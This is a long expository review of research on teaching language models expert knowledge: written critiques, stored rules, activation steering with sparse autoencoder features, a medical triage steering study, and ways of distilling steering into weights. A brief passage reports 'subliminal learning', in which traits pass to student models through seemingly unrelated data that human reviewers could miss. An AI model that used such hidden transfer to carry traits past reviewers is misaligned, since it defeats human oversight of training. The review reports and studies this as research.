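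### What kind of correction teaches most?

An expert with little time should probably mark the line where an answer goes wrong and leave the rest alone. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared critiques that followed a model's own steps with complete reference solutions. The critiques came from another model. Training with them led to scores 5.27 points higher than training with reference solutions, and 16.11 points higher than reinforcement learning on scores. A reference solution follows its own route and wording, so it pushes the model being trained to change even the steps it got right. Similarly, a nurse who rewrites a whole referral letter may teach the model her phrasing along with her judgement.

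An expert may not need to add a score to her written feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which used a model in place of the expert, reports that a reward model learned as much from written feedback alone as from feedback combined with the score and the deliberation behind it. Both methods closed about 80% of the performance gap.

Critiques can also help where no program can check the answer. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge model's critiques with the student model's other failed attempts to produce better answers to train on. On tests of conversation and writing, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.2 after this training and 40.1 after training on rubrics. The difference was smaller for the stronger Qwen3-8B, which averaged 69.3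 and 67.1 respectively.

Replacing the expert with a model makes such experiments affordable, but it removes the cases where the expert has knowledge that models lack. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a small example. The researchers planned to have GPT-5 mini write the feedback for a task with an unusual convention, arithmetic in base 9. The model had trouble accepting the convention, reasoned at great length and helped little in early trials, so they dropped it from that task. A model may likewise treat an expert's most valuable corrections as mistakes.

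### Corrections that models ignore or copy

Self-distillation assumes that a correction improves the model's next answer, but some corrections don't. In one of Klissarov and colleagues' examples, the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash received two precise mathematical corrections and repeated its wrong answer after each.

A correction can even make a mistake more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied small models that use tools by writing short commands, such as one to look up a contact. When a command fails, the software normally adds the command and the error message to the model's context. Gumaan calculated how likely each model was to write the failed command again, given four candidates. On average, the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

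To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The models were still much more likely to repeat the command, and the command's presence in the context alone explained 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat it did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made them repeat it more often, because they were then in the same situation that had led to the mistake. Describing the failure without quoting the command removed 76% of the effect.

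The largest of these models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger model copied less, so leading models may hardly be affected. But Hübotter and colleagues noticed something similar in a model with 8 billion parameters. When the teacher's context also included the student's original attempt, the teacher's answer got the same test result as that attempt 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% when the attempt was left out, and the trained student's accuracy was 44.5% instead of 48.3%. Experts may therefore teach a model more by writing what it should do than by quoting its bad answer at length.

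### What users know that models do not

An outside correction can help even a strong model that finds many of its own mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took chatbot answers that real users had criticised and had models revise them both with and without the user's remark, so the model got a second attempt either way. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the remark and in 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

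These users were not necessarily experts, and they were the only humans to write feedback in any of the experiments so far. A model judged whether each revision had addressed the user's remark, a test that favours models that have read the remark. The judgements also agreed only modestly with those of human annotators. In a cleaner experiment, the researchers planted errors in good answers and supplied artificial feedback. The success rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

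The study also found that a model judge often failed to recognise the improvement. The researchers picked out real cases in which only the revision made with the remark had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the right one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Developers who filter experts' corrections through such a judge may discard the ones that contain something new.

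However, some remarks should not be trained into a model. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement, not correcting a mistake. A model classified only 47.9% of the remarks as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The nurse's corrections may also reflect her hospital's equipment or one doctor's habits, and training them into the weights would apply them to every user of the model.

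### Storing corrections as rules

Developers can avoid this by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing each correction as a rule, with a note of where it applies. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built around a table of 159 records of cancer trials. Clinicians may ask for information the table does not list, such as how often patients received a drug. The system finds the relevant trials with a database query, and a language model works out the missing values.

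When an expert corrects some of these values, the model writes a short program that reproduces the corrections. The system normally accepts the program only if it gets at least 90% of them right, including some the model did not see while writing it. An expert can read the program before approving it, and the system uses it to answer later questions of the same kind without further reasoning by the model.

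The researchers simulated the corrections by supplying the reference answers to 299 questions. The system used these to produce 24 programs and 72 stored queries. On 1,201 other questions, a score that penalises both missing and wrong values rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. To check that the system had not just memorised values, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

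Scores hardly changed for most kinds of question but rose sharply for a few. The score on questions about dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%. The score on questions about drugs that block the growth of a tumour's blood vessels fell from 100% to 5.9%, because the system applied a rule it had learned for a similar kind of question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that experts must approve every rule. But this rule may have looked sensible for the questions it came from, so an expert would also have to check where the system uses it.

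No clinician used the system in the study. The reference answers came from fixed functions, so short programs could in principle reproduce them. The experiment shows that a stored rule can carry over to new trials, but not that rules can capture judgement that clinicians struggle to explain.

A model may not follow even a clearly worded rule. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected one user's corrections to coding agents, such as reminders to delete temporary files. The study then gave six models new tasks and checked whether the results respected the user's preferences.

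| What the model had | Preferences respected |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections found by a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules in its context | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Some models repeated the rule in their plan and then broke it. The researchers therefore built TellOnce, which turns each correction into a rule with conditions and exceptions, compares it with existing rules, and prepares a check where possible. If a later answer fails the check, the system prompts the model to revise it. In a test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated preferences in 39.2% of one benchmark's rounds with TellOnce, 55.5% when it had the same relevant rules only as text, and 81.5% with the best competing memory system.

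These preferences are easy to state, and many are easy to check. If the meaning of a correction remains unclear, TellOnce leaves the rule inactive. That is sensible for a coding agent, but it would exclude a remark like "this one worries me", which may be all an experienced nurse can say.

### Permanence, auditability and reach

| | Correction in the conversation | Stored rule | Correction trained into the weights |
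|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Ends with the conversation | Lasts until somebody changes it | Lasts while developers keep the model, unless later training weakens it |
| Auditability | Anyone can read it | Experts can read, approve and withdraw it | Developers can only infer it from tests |
| Reach | One conversation | Cases in which the system finds the rule and the model follows it | Possibly cases that nobody described, rightly or wrongly |

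A file of the nurse's corrections can outlast changes to a model's weights, because developers replace their models often, and what the old one learned from her is lost. Developers can use the file with any model and train the next one on it. The file is also easier to update. If a hospital changes its guideline on heart tracings, somebody can edit the rule in a minute. Removing the old guideline from the weights takes more training and testing, unless experts can one day correct a model's internal features directly.

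Training a model on corrections can help with more cases than giving it written rules. A rule about older patients with diabetes helps the bus driver only if the system connects it with a note that mentions metformin and curry. Much of the nurse's judgement consists of making that connection. A model trained on many of her corrections might make it unaided, but the experiments give little evidence of such learning outside puzzles, programming, mathematics and science questions.

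None of these studies compares training a model on an expert's corrections with giving a model the same corrections as rules. Song and colleagues come closest, since they also tried Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to improve a text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On Knights and Knaves it scored 0.055, no better than the untrained model. On stories it scored 8.25, close to self-distillation's 8.80, but on varied writing it scored 5.30, below the untrained model's 5.71. Text could apparently convey what a good story needs but not give the model a skill it lacked, and what it conveyed did not carry over to other kinds of writing. Developers could therefore use an expert's corrections as rules from the start, and train on them once there are enough to test whether the model applies them in the right places.

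## Can inference-time steering supply or correct expert knowledge?

The triage nurse's correction about metformin could go into the model's context, a stored rule or the model's weights. Inference-time steering instead changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it answers. This is appealing for tacit knowledge because nobody has to state a rule. An expert could sort a few hundred of the model's answers into sound and unsound without giving reasons, and a researcher could then look for differences between the activations that produced each group.

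The idea is older than today's language models. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces it to image generators, where researchers found they could change a face's expression by moving the model's internal representation in one direction. In 2017, other researchers found a single "sentiment neuron" in a model that wrote text, and by fixing its value they could push the text towards the sentiment they wanted.

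### Building and applying a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every word or piece of a word has its own list of activations, typically a few thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. Call this list h. To build a steering vector for a trait such as urgency, a researcher collects the activations at one layer for examples with the trait and for examples without it, then subtracts one average from the other:

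v = average of h with the trait − average of h without the trait.

When the model answers a new request, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Here is an invented example with two activations. The first is high when the model is about to recommend urgent action, and the second is high when the patient's note suggests heart trouble. (Real activations rarely correspond to single concepts like this.) Two urgent answers have the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two unhurried answers have (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, (3, 0). The second activation varied between patients but averaged 2 in both groups, so it cancels out.

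Suppose the bus driver's note produces h = (1, 4), and the later layers recommend a heart tracing whenever the first number exceeds 3. Without steering, the model suggests an antacid. With α = 0.5 the activations become (2.5, 4), so the first number is still below 3. With α = 1 they become (4, 4), and the model recommends the tracing.

The result depends heavily on which activations go into the averages. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes experiments that varied only this choice, using three models and four families of tasks. The best vectors came from activations recorded when the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour, and it mattered less whether the behaviour appeared somewhere in the text. The model's own answers, sorted by the nurse, may therefore be a better source than the nurse's own notes.

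### One shift for every patient

Steering adds the same vector for every patient, including the pensioner with diabetes and a cut thumb. Suppose the word "diabetic" in her note produces the activations (2, 0). With α = 1 they become (5, 0), so the model orders a heart tracing for her too. A smaller α does not help, because she starts closer to the cut-off of 3 than the bus driver does, so any α that takes him above it also takes her above it.

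This holds whenever the later layers decide by a weighted sum of the activations, w · h + b. Steering changes the sum to

w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v).

The last term is the same for every patient, so steering raises every score equally, which has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. This can make a model more cautious in general, but its ranking of patients by urgency stays the same.

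Real models do more than compute a weighted sum, so the same steering vector can have different effects in different cases. If the later layers in the example ordered a tracing only when both numbers exceeded 3, steering would produce one for the bus driver, at (4, 4), but not for the pensioner, at (5, 0). This would work only because the model had already computed the second number and its later layers used it to make the exception. The vector would add only urgency. Later layers can also weaken or cancel the vector's effect, and researchers can seldom predict which will happen.

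Experiments are consistent with this. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering at three levels of detail. For example, a model had to express autonomy in general, then through self-directed choices, then by using the word "self-authored". A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for the trait, for following the user's request and for fluency, and the researchers combined the three scores. With the model Gemma-2-9B, simple averaged vectors scored about 3 on the general traits, roughly as well as written instructions. On the most specific requirements they scored below 0.1, while instructions still scored about 3. Vectors trained on examples fell less, to just under 2. Using a particular word differs from following a rule with exceptions, but both require more than a general tendency.

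An instruction in the context can act more selectively. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, computed a model's activations for the same answer with and without an instruction in the context, and took the difference at each word. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others. They then trained a form of steering that varies in the same way:

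h′ = h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b).

This version could handle the pensioner. If λ(h) is one third of the second number, minus one third, with negative results set to zero, the bus driver gets λ = 1 and moves to (4, 4) as before. The pensioner gets λ = 0 and stays at (2, 0). But finding the right w and b takes training data. Heyman and Vandeputte trained on answers the model wrote while following an instruction, and could keep only those where it had followed the instruction well. Their method therefore cannot convey anything that an expert cannot put into an instruction.

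### Steering by features

Averaging mixes together all the differences between two groups of examples. A sparse autoencoder is a finer tool, a separate network that turns the activations h into a much longer list of features, z, and then turns z back into an approximate copy of h. Nearly all the features are zero for any one word. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used this method on models that write chest X-ray reports. They turned 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, with at most 64 active at a time. Some features respond to things people can name, such as a type of finding or a stock phrase.

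To steer, the researchers edit the list z to get z′, for instance by setting a harmful feature to zero and doubling a useful one. They then add only the effect of the edit:

h′ = h + α(decode(z′) − decode(z)).

The "decode" step turns features back into activations. It reconstructs h imperfectly, so replacing h with decode(z′) would add errors unrelated to the edit. Subtracting decode(z) removes those errors.

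Doubling a feature changes the model's output only on inputs where the feature is active. If a feature for heart trouble is zero in the note about the cut thumb, doubling it leaves it at zero. Researchers can also fix a feature at a set value, but this affects every input, much like an ordinary steering vector. Both methods work only on features that already exist in the model.

### Does steering draw out knowledge or teach it?

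Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, which was developing steering tools, stated the common view in *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* (Ho, 2024). He wrote that steering uses what a model already represents, and that developers who want to add new knowledge should fine-tune the model instead.

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, provide some evidence for this view. They steered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 18 tests, using vectors made from the models' own mistakes. In one version, they took each training question that a model had got wrong and recorded its activations for the question with the right answer and with the answer it had chosen. The vector was the average difference between the two. Accuracy rose by 10.1% on tests of social bias, 5.2% on moral judgements and 34.8% on two tests of truthfulness and flattery. Steering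 did not reliably improve accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning (OpenBookQA and ARC, which ask science questions, and questions from the American law school entrance exam), although one of the models improved on all three.

The vector is an average of the differences between right and wrong answers, which suggests why it does not convey facts. Suppose a model answers that London is the capital of France and makes a thousand other unrelated mistakes. The difference between "Paris" and "London" enters the average once, divided by about a thousand, and the other corrections point in different directions. Averaging preserves what the right answers have in common, such as being less stereotyped or less flattering, but a thousand separate facts have little in common.

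Steering can still beat fine-tuning when a model has the knowledge but does not use it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, steering raised the accuracy of an older model, Vicuna-7B, by 22%. Fine-tuning alone, also on TruthfulQA, raised it by only 9%. The model's original training data probably contained many of the correct answers, along with the popular wrong ones.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its method also changed only the activations and left the weights alone, but the resulting models came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, averaged over six tests that included mathematics and science questions. The intervention had at most 0.04% as many trained parameters as the model has parameters.

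The two studies use the word "steering" for quite different things. At every layer, Adila and colleagues replace h with

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h),

where W₁ condenses the activations to a few numbers (eight in the main tests), W₂ expands them again, and φ is an optional further step that the main tests left out. Training sets W₁ and W₂ to reduce the model's errors on the training examples, just as fine-tuning sets the weights. The change depends on h, so the bus driver and the pensioner can receive different ones. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, W₁ and W₂ together contain about two million numbers. Cui and Chen's vector has a few thousand, and it adds the same amount to every input.

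Changing a model's activations can have the same effect as fine-tuning when the change depends on the input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by the weights W, giving Wh. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the output becomes Wh + ΔWh. Leaving W alone and adding ΔWh to the layer's output gives exactly the same result. A constant vector could match this only if ΔWh were the same for every input. Adila and colleagues prove a more general version for small changes to the kind of layer that most language models use.

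Their intervention can therefore learn from training data, including an expert's verdicts, and store what it learns outside the model's weights. It also has the problems that come with training on those verdicts. For example, if the records leave out slurred speech, an intervention trained on them cannot detect it.

Even a constant vector can encode some information this way. When Adila and colleagues trained one vector for each layer, the models averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. How well steering works therefore depends partly on how researchers obtain the vector and partly on whether it can vary with the input.

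Matching fine-tuning does not prove that the models learned anything new, because fine-tuning often draws out existing abilities too. In one of Adila and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning through such an intervention raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 10.2% to over 84%. The model's makers had already trained it on a stronger model's reasoning, so it probably already had much of this ability. A better test would use facts that a model certainly lacks, like the invented biographies in Dang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Neither Cui and Chen nor Adila and colleagues ran such a test.

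### Steering compared with written instructions

An expert who can put her advice into words may not need steering. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, instructions scored an average of 3.10 across all three levels of detail, compared with 2.56 for trained vectors, 1.98 for simple averaged vectors and 0.81 for no steering. Steering did better in Heyman and Vandeputte's work, where their selective method compared favourably with instructions on two of three benchmarks. Cui and Chen found that steering alone was not consistently better than giving a model ten examples in its context, but that combining the two worked better than the examples alone.

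Steering has practical advantages. A steering vector for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up less than 10 kilobytes, and developers can switch it on for one request and off for the next. They can also set its strength to any value, whereas an instruction such as "be slightly more cautious" doesn't specify an exact amount. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as easy to reverse and as specific, meaning that it has little effect on behaviour it isn't meant to change.

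Recent results cast doubt on the second rating. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusing requests. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general tests by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, with a margin for statistical uncertainty. Raj then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions.

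| Permitted loss on each general test | Combinations in which any steering was allowed | Of these, still effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behaviour carried over well to new questions. Most failures at the tightest budget came from lost capability, although Raj notes that the margin for uncertainty makes that budget especially hard to meet.

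The 3-point budget protected three tests but not GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The size of this loss is uncertain, because Raj used only 64 of the problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. It would still worry a hospital, because a model steered towards caution might do well on every test of caution and get worse at calculating doses.

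Steering also worked less predictably when the models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options. Steering raised and lowered flattery as intended, but invented content rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, whether Raj steered towards it or away from it.

Part of the damage comes from steering too strongly. Cui and Chen found that the settings that worked best against flattery lowered accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge by 21 points on average. The loss shrank to about 9 points when they ruled out the highest strengths. Steering for a shorter time may also help. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that changing the activations for only a few words or pieces of words, sometimes just one, often keeps much of the effect and does less harm to general abilities.

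### Steering a model that misses emergencies

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on a task very like the nurse's. A model read a patient's message, decided whether it contained a hazard and recommended what to do. If the model registered the hazard internally but failed to act on it, steering might correct that failure.

The researchers used 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an allergic reaction. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians judged every case and settled disagreements by discussion.

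Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a hazard from the model's activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 98.2% on cases held out from its training. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, and guessing would give 50%.

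The probe classified 96% of all cases correctly, and the model's answers were right in 70%. This comparison is fairer than the gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues describe as the difference between what the model knows and what it does. Their gap subtracts the model's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, whereas sensitivity depends on the model's threshold for calling a case urgent rather than harmless.

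The gap is still large, and the researchers tried four ways of closing it. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts, whose values a person can override. The researchers picked 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard and set them to various values. The other three methods changed the activations of Qwen:

- Sparse autoencoder features. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and fixed the top 20 at the average level they had in hazards that the model had caught.
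- Activation patching. They subtracted the average activations for missed hazards from those for caught hazards, and added the result at layer 22 of the model's 28.
- A "truthfulness separator vector". Despite its name, this is the same kind of difference between caught and missed hazards, added at layer 23.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
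| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The figures for Steerling-8B cover only the cases the physician wrote. Overriding its hazard concepts worked no better than overriding random ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The separator vector did no better than a random direction at strength 1. At strength 10 it corrected 24% of the missed hazards, the best result of the study, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, a random direction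 lost six more hazards than it corrected, whereas the separator vector corrected ten more than it lost, so the direction seems to have mattered when the steering was strong.

The 24% may still be too high, because the researchers built the separator vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on and tried several strengths on those cases. The results also cover only real hazards, so they leave out false alarms. Pushing the model towards "hazard" is likely to make it treat some of the 256 harmless messages as emergencies, as happened with the cut thumb.

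### How far can the triage results be trusted?

The scoring is a serious weakness. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and "emergency room". The models had instructions to advise a care coordinator, so they often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program did not count. When the researchers improved the list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity without steering rose from 45% to 73%, so about half of its 79 "misses" were apparently acceptable answers that the program had not recognised. Basu and colleagues argue that this does not bias their results, because they scored the steered and unsteered answers in the same way. But some of the 19 corrections could be changes of wording, from advice about the patient to advice addressed to the patient.

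The probe's 98.2% is also weaker evidence of medical knowledge than it appears. Nearly all the hazards were in the cases written by a physician, and most of the harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that recognised only which set a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 83% and classify 80% of cases correctly, which is better than the model's own answers. The probe also reached 96% at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. It may therefore have relied partly on style and vocabulary. Separate scores for physician-written and real cases would help to settle this, but Basu and colleagues report only a combined score.

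The probe also learned from the physicians' verdicts. A good score shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the cases once somebody has supplied the answers. It does not show that the model makes this distinction itself. If the model does not, steering may have little to draw out.

It is unclear why steering with the sparse autoencoder failed completely. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but they did not test this. Their autoencoder may have been poor. They trained it on only 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, so changing 20 of them may have made too little difference. A fault in the set-up could also explain why even doubling the steering strength had no effect.

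Both models are small, and Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024. A current leading model might miss far fewer hazards, leaving less for steering to correct. In the study, several standard methods failed to make a small model reliable at triage, but this does not show that steering is bound to fail.

### More favourable medical results

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, perhaps because they chose features by their effect on the model's output. Basu and colleagues had picked features that were more active when a hazard was present. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also started by comparing activity, and selected the roughly 500 features at each of four layers that differed most between good and bad X-ray reports. But they then turned these features off one at a time and counted the errors in the model's reports on 100 validation cases. In later reports, they suppressed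 features if turning them off had reduced errors and boosted them if it had increased errors.

On 3,314 test images, a combined score of report quality rose by a relative 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% for the three models. The model with the biggest gain had already been trained for this task with reinforcement learning.

For one of the models, RadVLM, however, steering reduced missed findings by 654 but added 1,112 false ones, and total significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. The main score still improved because recovering a missed finding raises it more than adding a false one lowers it. Fewer missed findings and more false ones are what one would expect from a lower cut-off for reporting a finding. The researchers attribute much of the increase to stock phrases and repetition, and suggest that users who want fewer false findings could reduce the steering strength.

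Results on a second collection of X-rays were better. With the same features and settings, RadVLM missed 850 fewer findings, and its total errors fell by 713. A program scored the reports in both cases, so it remains uncertain whether radiologists would prefer the steered ones.

The researchers also found that the features worth boosting affected similar types of errors in all three models, but those worth suppressing differed much more. An expert who had helped to suppress one model's harmful features would probably have to start again with its successor.

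*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards broad groups of diseases, such as those of the heart and circulation. It used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries written by doctors. Trained coders had already assigned each summary a diagnosis code, so the researchers needed no new expert labelling. For each of 17 disease groups, the researchers built a vector from the sparse autoencoder features that distinguished its summaries from the rest. Three models then each wrote diagnoses for 1,624 held-out summaries.

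Steering towards the correct group produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Random directions did not help, and steering towards the wrong group made the models worse, so the vectors carried medical meaning. But the researchers chose each vector according to the patient's true disease group and counted any diagnosis in that group as correct, so the model in effect received a hint about the answer. They argue that hospitals often have such information, since a patient in the cardiology department probably has a heart problem. But then somebody could just write the department into the context. On a separate multiple-choice version of the task, telling models that they were the right kind of specialist raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points.

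The study also helps explain why good probes may not lead to good steering. The disease group was almost equally easy to read from the activations at every depth, but steering worked much better at some depths than at others. In one model, the effect at the best depth was more than ten times as large as at others where the group was just as readable. Basu and colleagues chose their layers by how well the activations there separated caught from missed hazards, or hazards from harmless cases, so another layer might have given them better results.

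### Reading activations without changing them

An expert's verdicts could also be useful without any steering. Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe alongside the model to flag cases the model may have misjudged, so that a person can review them. The nurse would label a few hundred notes by whether they worry her, without explaining why, and the probe would learn which activations go with her concern. It would still need testing on notes from other sources, in case it had learned the style of the training notes instead.

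Activations may also help developers choose between answers to the same question. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had a model take on three different roles to answer questions about bones and muscles, and measured how strongly it activated the matching disease group while writing each answer. A surgeon in training and a medical student then compared the answers in pairs. They preferred the answer with the stronger activation in 56% of pairs, which could be chance. In the quarter of pairs where the activations differed most, they preferred it 76% of the time. Two raters, one of them still a student, are too few to establish that stronger activation indicates a better answer.

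Neither method improves the model's written answers. To improve them, Basu and colleagues propose using directions found by probes to guide weight updates during training.

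## Can the effect of steering be trained into a model?

A steering vector works only while it is being added to the model's activations, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. A hospital that wanted the effect of the nurse's vector would have to run extra software with every answer. Researchers have tried three ways of making the effect last: calculating a change to the weights that has the same effect as the vector, training an unsteered copy of the model to answer as the steered one does, and steering the model only during training.

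### Writing a vector into the weights

Some layers compute Wh + b, where W is a table of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds to every result. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector v with strength m gives

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv),

so developers can get the same effect by changing the bias from b to b + mv.

Many language models have no bias in the layers that matter. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain what is possible in that case. A layer that only multiplies by W cannot add a constant, but it can strengthen whatever its output already contains along a direction d of length 1. Replacing W with

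W′ = W + a d dᵀW

multiplies that part of the output by 1 + a. In the invented example of the last section, the first activation stood for urgency, and the model ordered a heart tracing when it exceeded 3. The bus driver had a value of 1, and the pensioner with the cut thumb had 2. With a = 1 the values double to 2 and 4, so the model orders a tracing for the pensioner and still sends the bus driver home. Amplification does most where the tendency is already strong, and it cannot create one that is absent.

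Neither calculation gives the model any new knowledge. It only makes the push permanent.

Researchers can also go the other way and turn a change in the weights into a steering vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a fine-tuned model whose weights differ from the original by ΔW. They scale the difference by s, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. For each input x, they calculate how fast the activations h(x, s) begin to change as s rises from 0, and they average this rate over many inputs:

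v = average over x of ∂h(x, s)/∂s at s = 0.

The vector is only an approximation, for two reasons. As s grows, the activations may not keep changing at the same rate, which causes an error of at most about half the largest second derivative times s². The rate also differs between inputs, and averaging removes those differences. Suppose fine-tuning had moved the bus driver's activations by (3, 0) and left the pensioner's unchanged. The vector would be (1.5, 0) for both, so the exception would be lost. Kunda and colleagues report that their vectors control behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods do, but averaging would still remove the exceptions from an expert's rule.

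### Training a model to match its steered copy

The methods that trained written corrections into a model used a teacher that was given the correction and a student that was not. A steering vector can replace the correction. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) had a model attempt 512 mathematics problems four times each. It separated the attempts that reached the right answer within a length limit from all the others, including correct attempts that were too long. The vector was the rescaled difference between the two groups' average activations.

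In training, the student wrote its own answer to each problem without the steering vector. At every word, a frozen copy of the original model with the vector added computed probabilities for the next word, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore didn't need the vector afterwards.

On four mathematics competitions, the average accuracy of five models rose by 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points. These gains were 0.1 to 2.9 points larger than those from training with a teacher that had the reference solution instead of the vector. The models could already solve many such problems on some attempts, so the training probably made an existing ability more reliable. Some of the benefit may come from conciseness, because a vector that separated short correct attempts from long ones also helped.

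In this study a program checked the answers, but a nurse could judge the model's letters instead. However, if the resulting vector made the teacher order a heart tracing for the pensioner, the student would learn to order one too.

Steering can also correct a fault in a teacher that has extra information. In *Steering the Teacher* (2026), the teacher reads the reference solution while it scores the student's answer, so it may favour phrases that cite a solution the student cannot see. The researchers steered the teacher away from such citations and towards reconsidering its steps. Too much steering towards reconsidering led to overly long answers. A teacher that had read the nurse's remark about a patient might need similar steering, so that the student doesn't learn to mention remarks nobody made.

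A student model can learn a steering vector even from texts that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on a steered model's output, including plain sequences of numbers, always learned the steering vector, although the trait did not always appear in what they wrote. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of such hidden transfer usually need tens of thousands of examples. Still, an expert who approved every training text could miss some of what the model would learn.

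### Steering a model only while it trains

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, steered the student itself. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model practises continuing reference answers, whereas in use it has to continue its own. The researchers measured this gap for each training question:

v = h(reference answer) − h(model's own answer),

where h is the average of the activations over the whole answer at a middle layer. In the most successful version, they turned the activations a tenth of the way towards h + v at every word of the answer, without changing their overall size. They removed the vectors once training was over.

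The table gives the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% |
| Turning activations towards each question's vector during training | 64.1% |
| Adding each question's vector during training | 62.9% |
| Adding random vectors during training | 54.8% |
| Subtracting the average vector during training | 54.6% |
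| Ordinary fine-tuning, average vector added only at test time | 44.4% |

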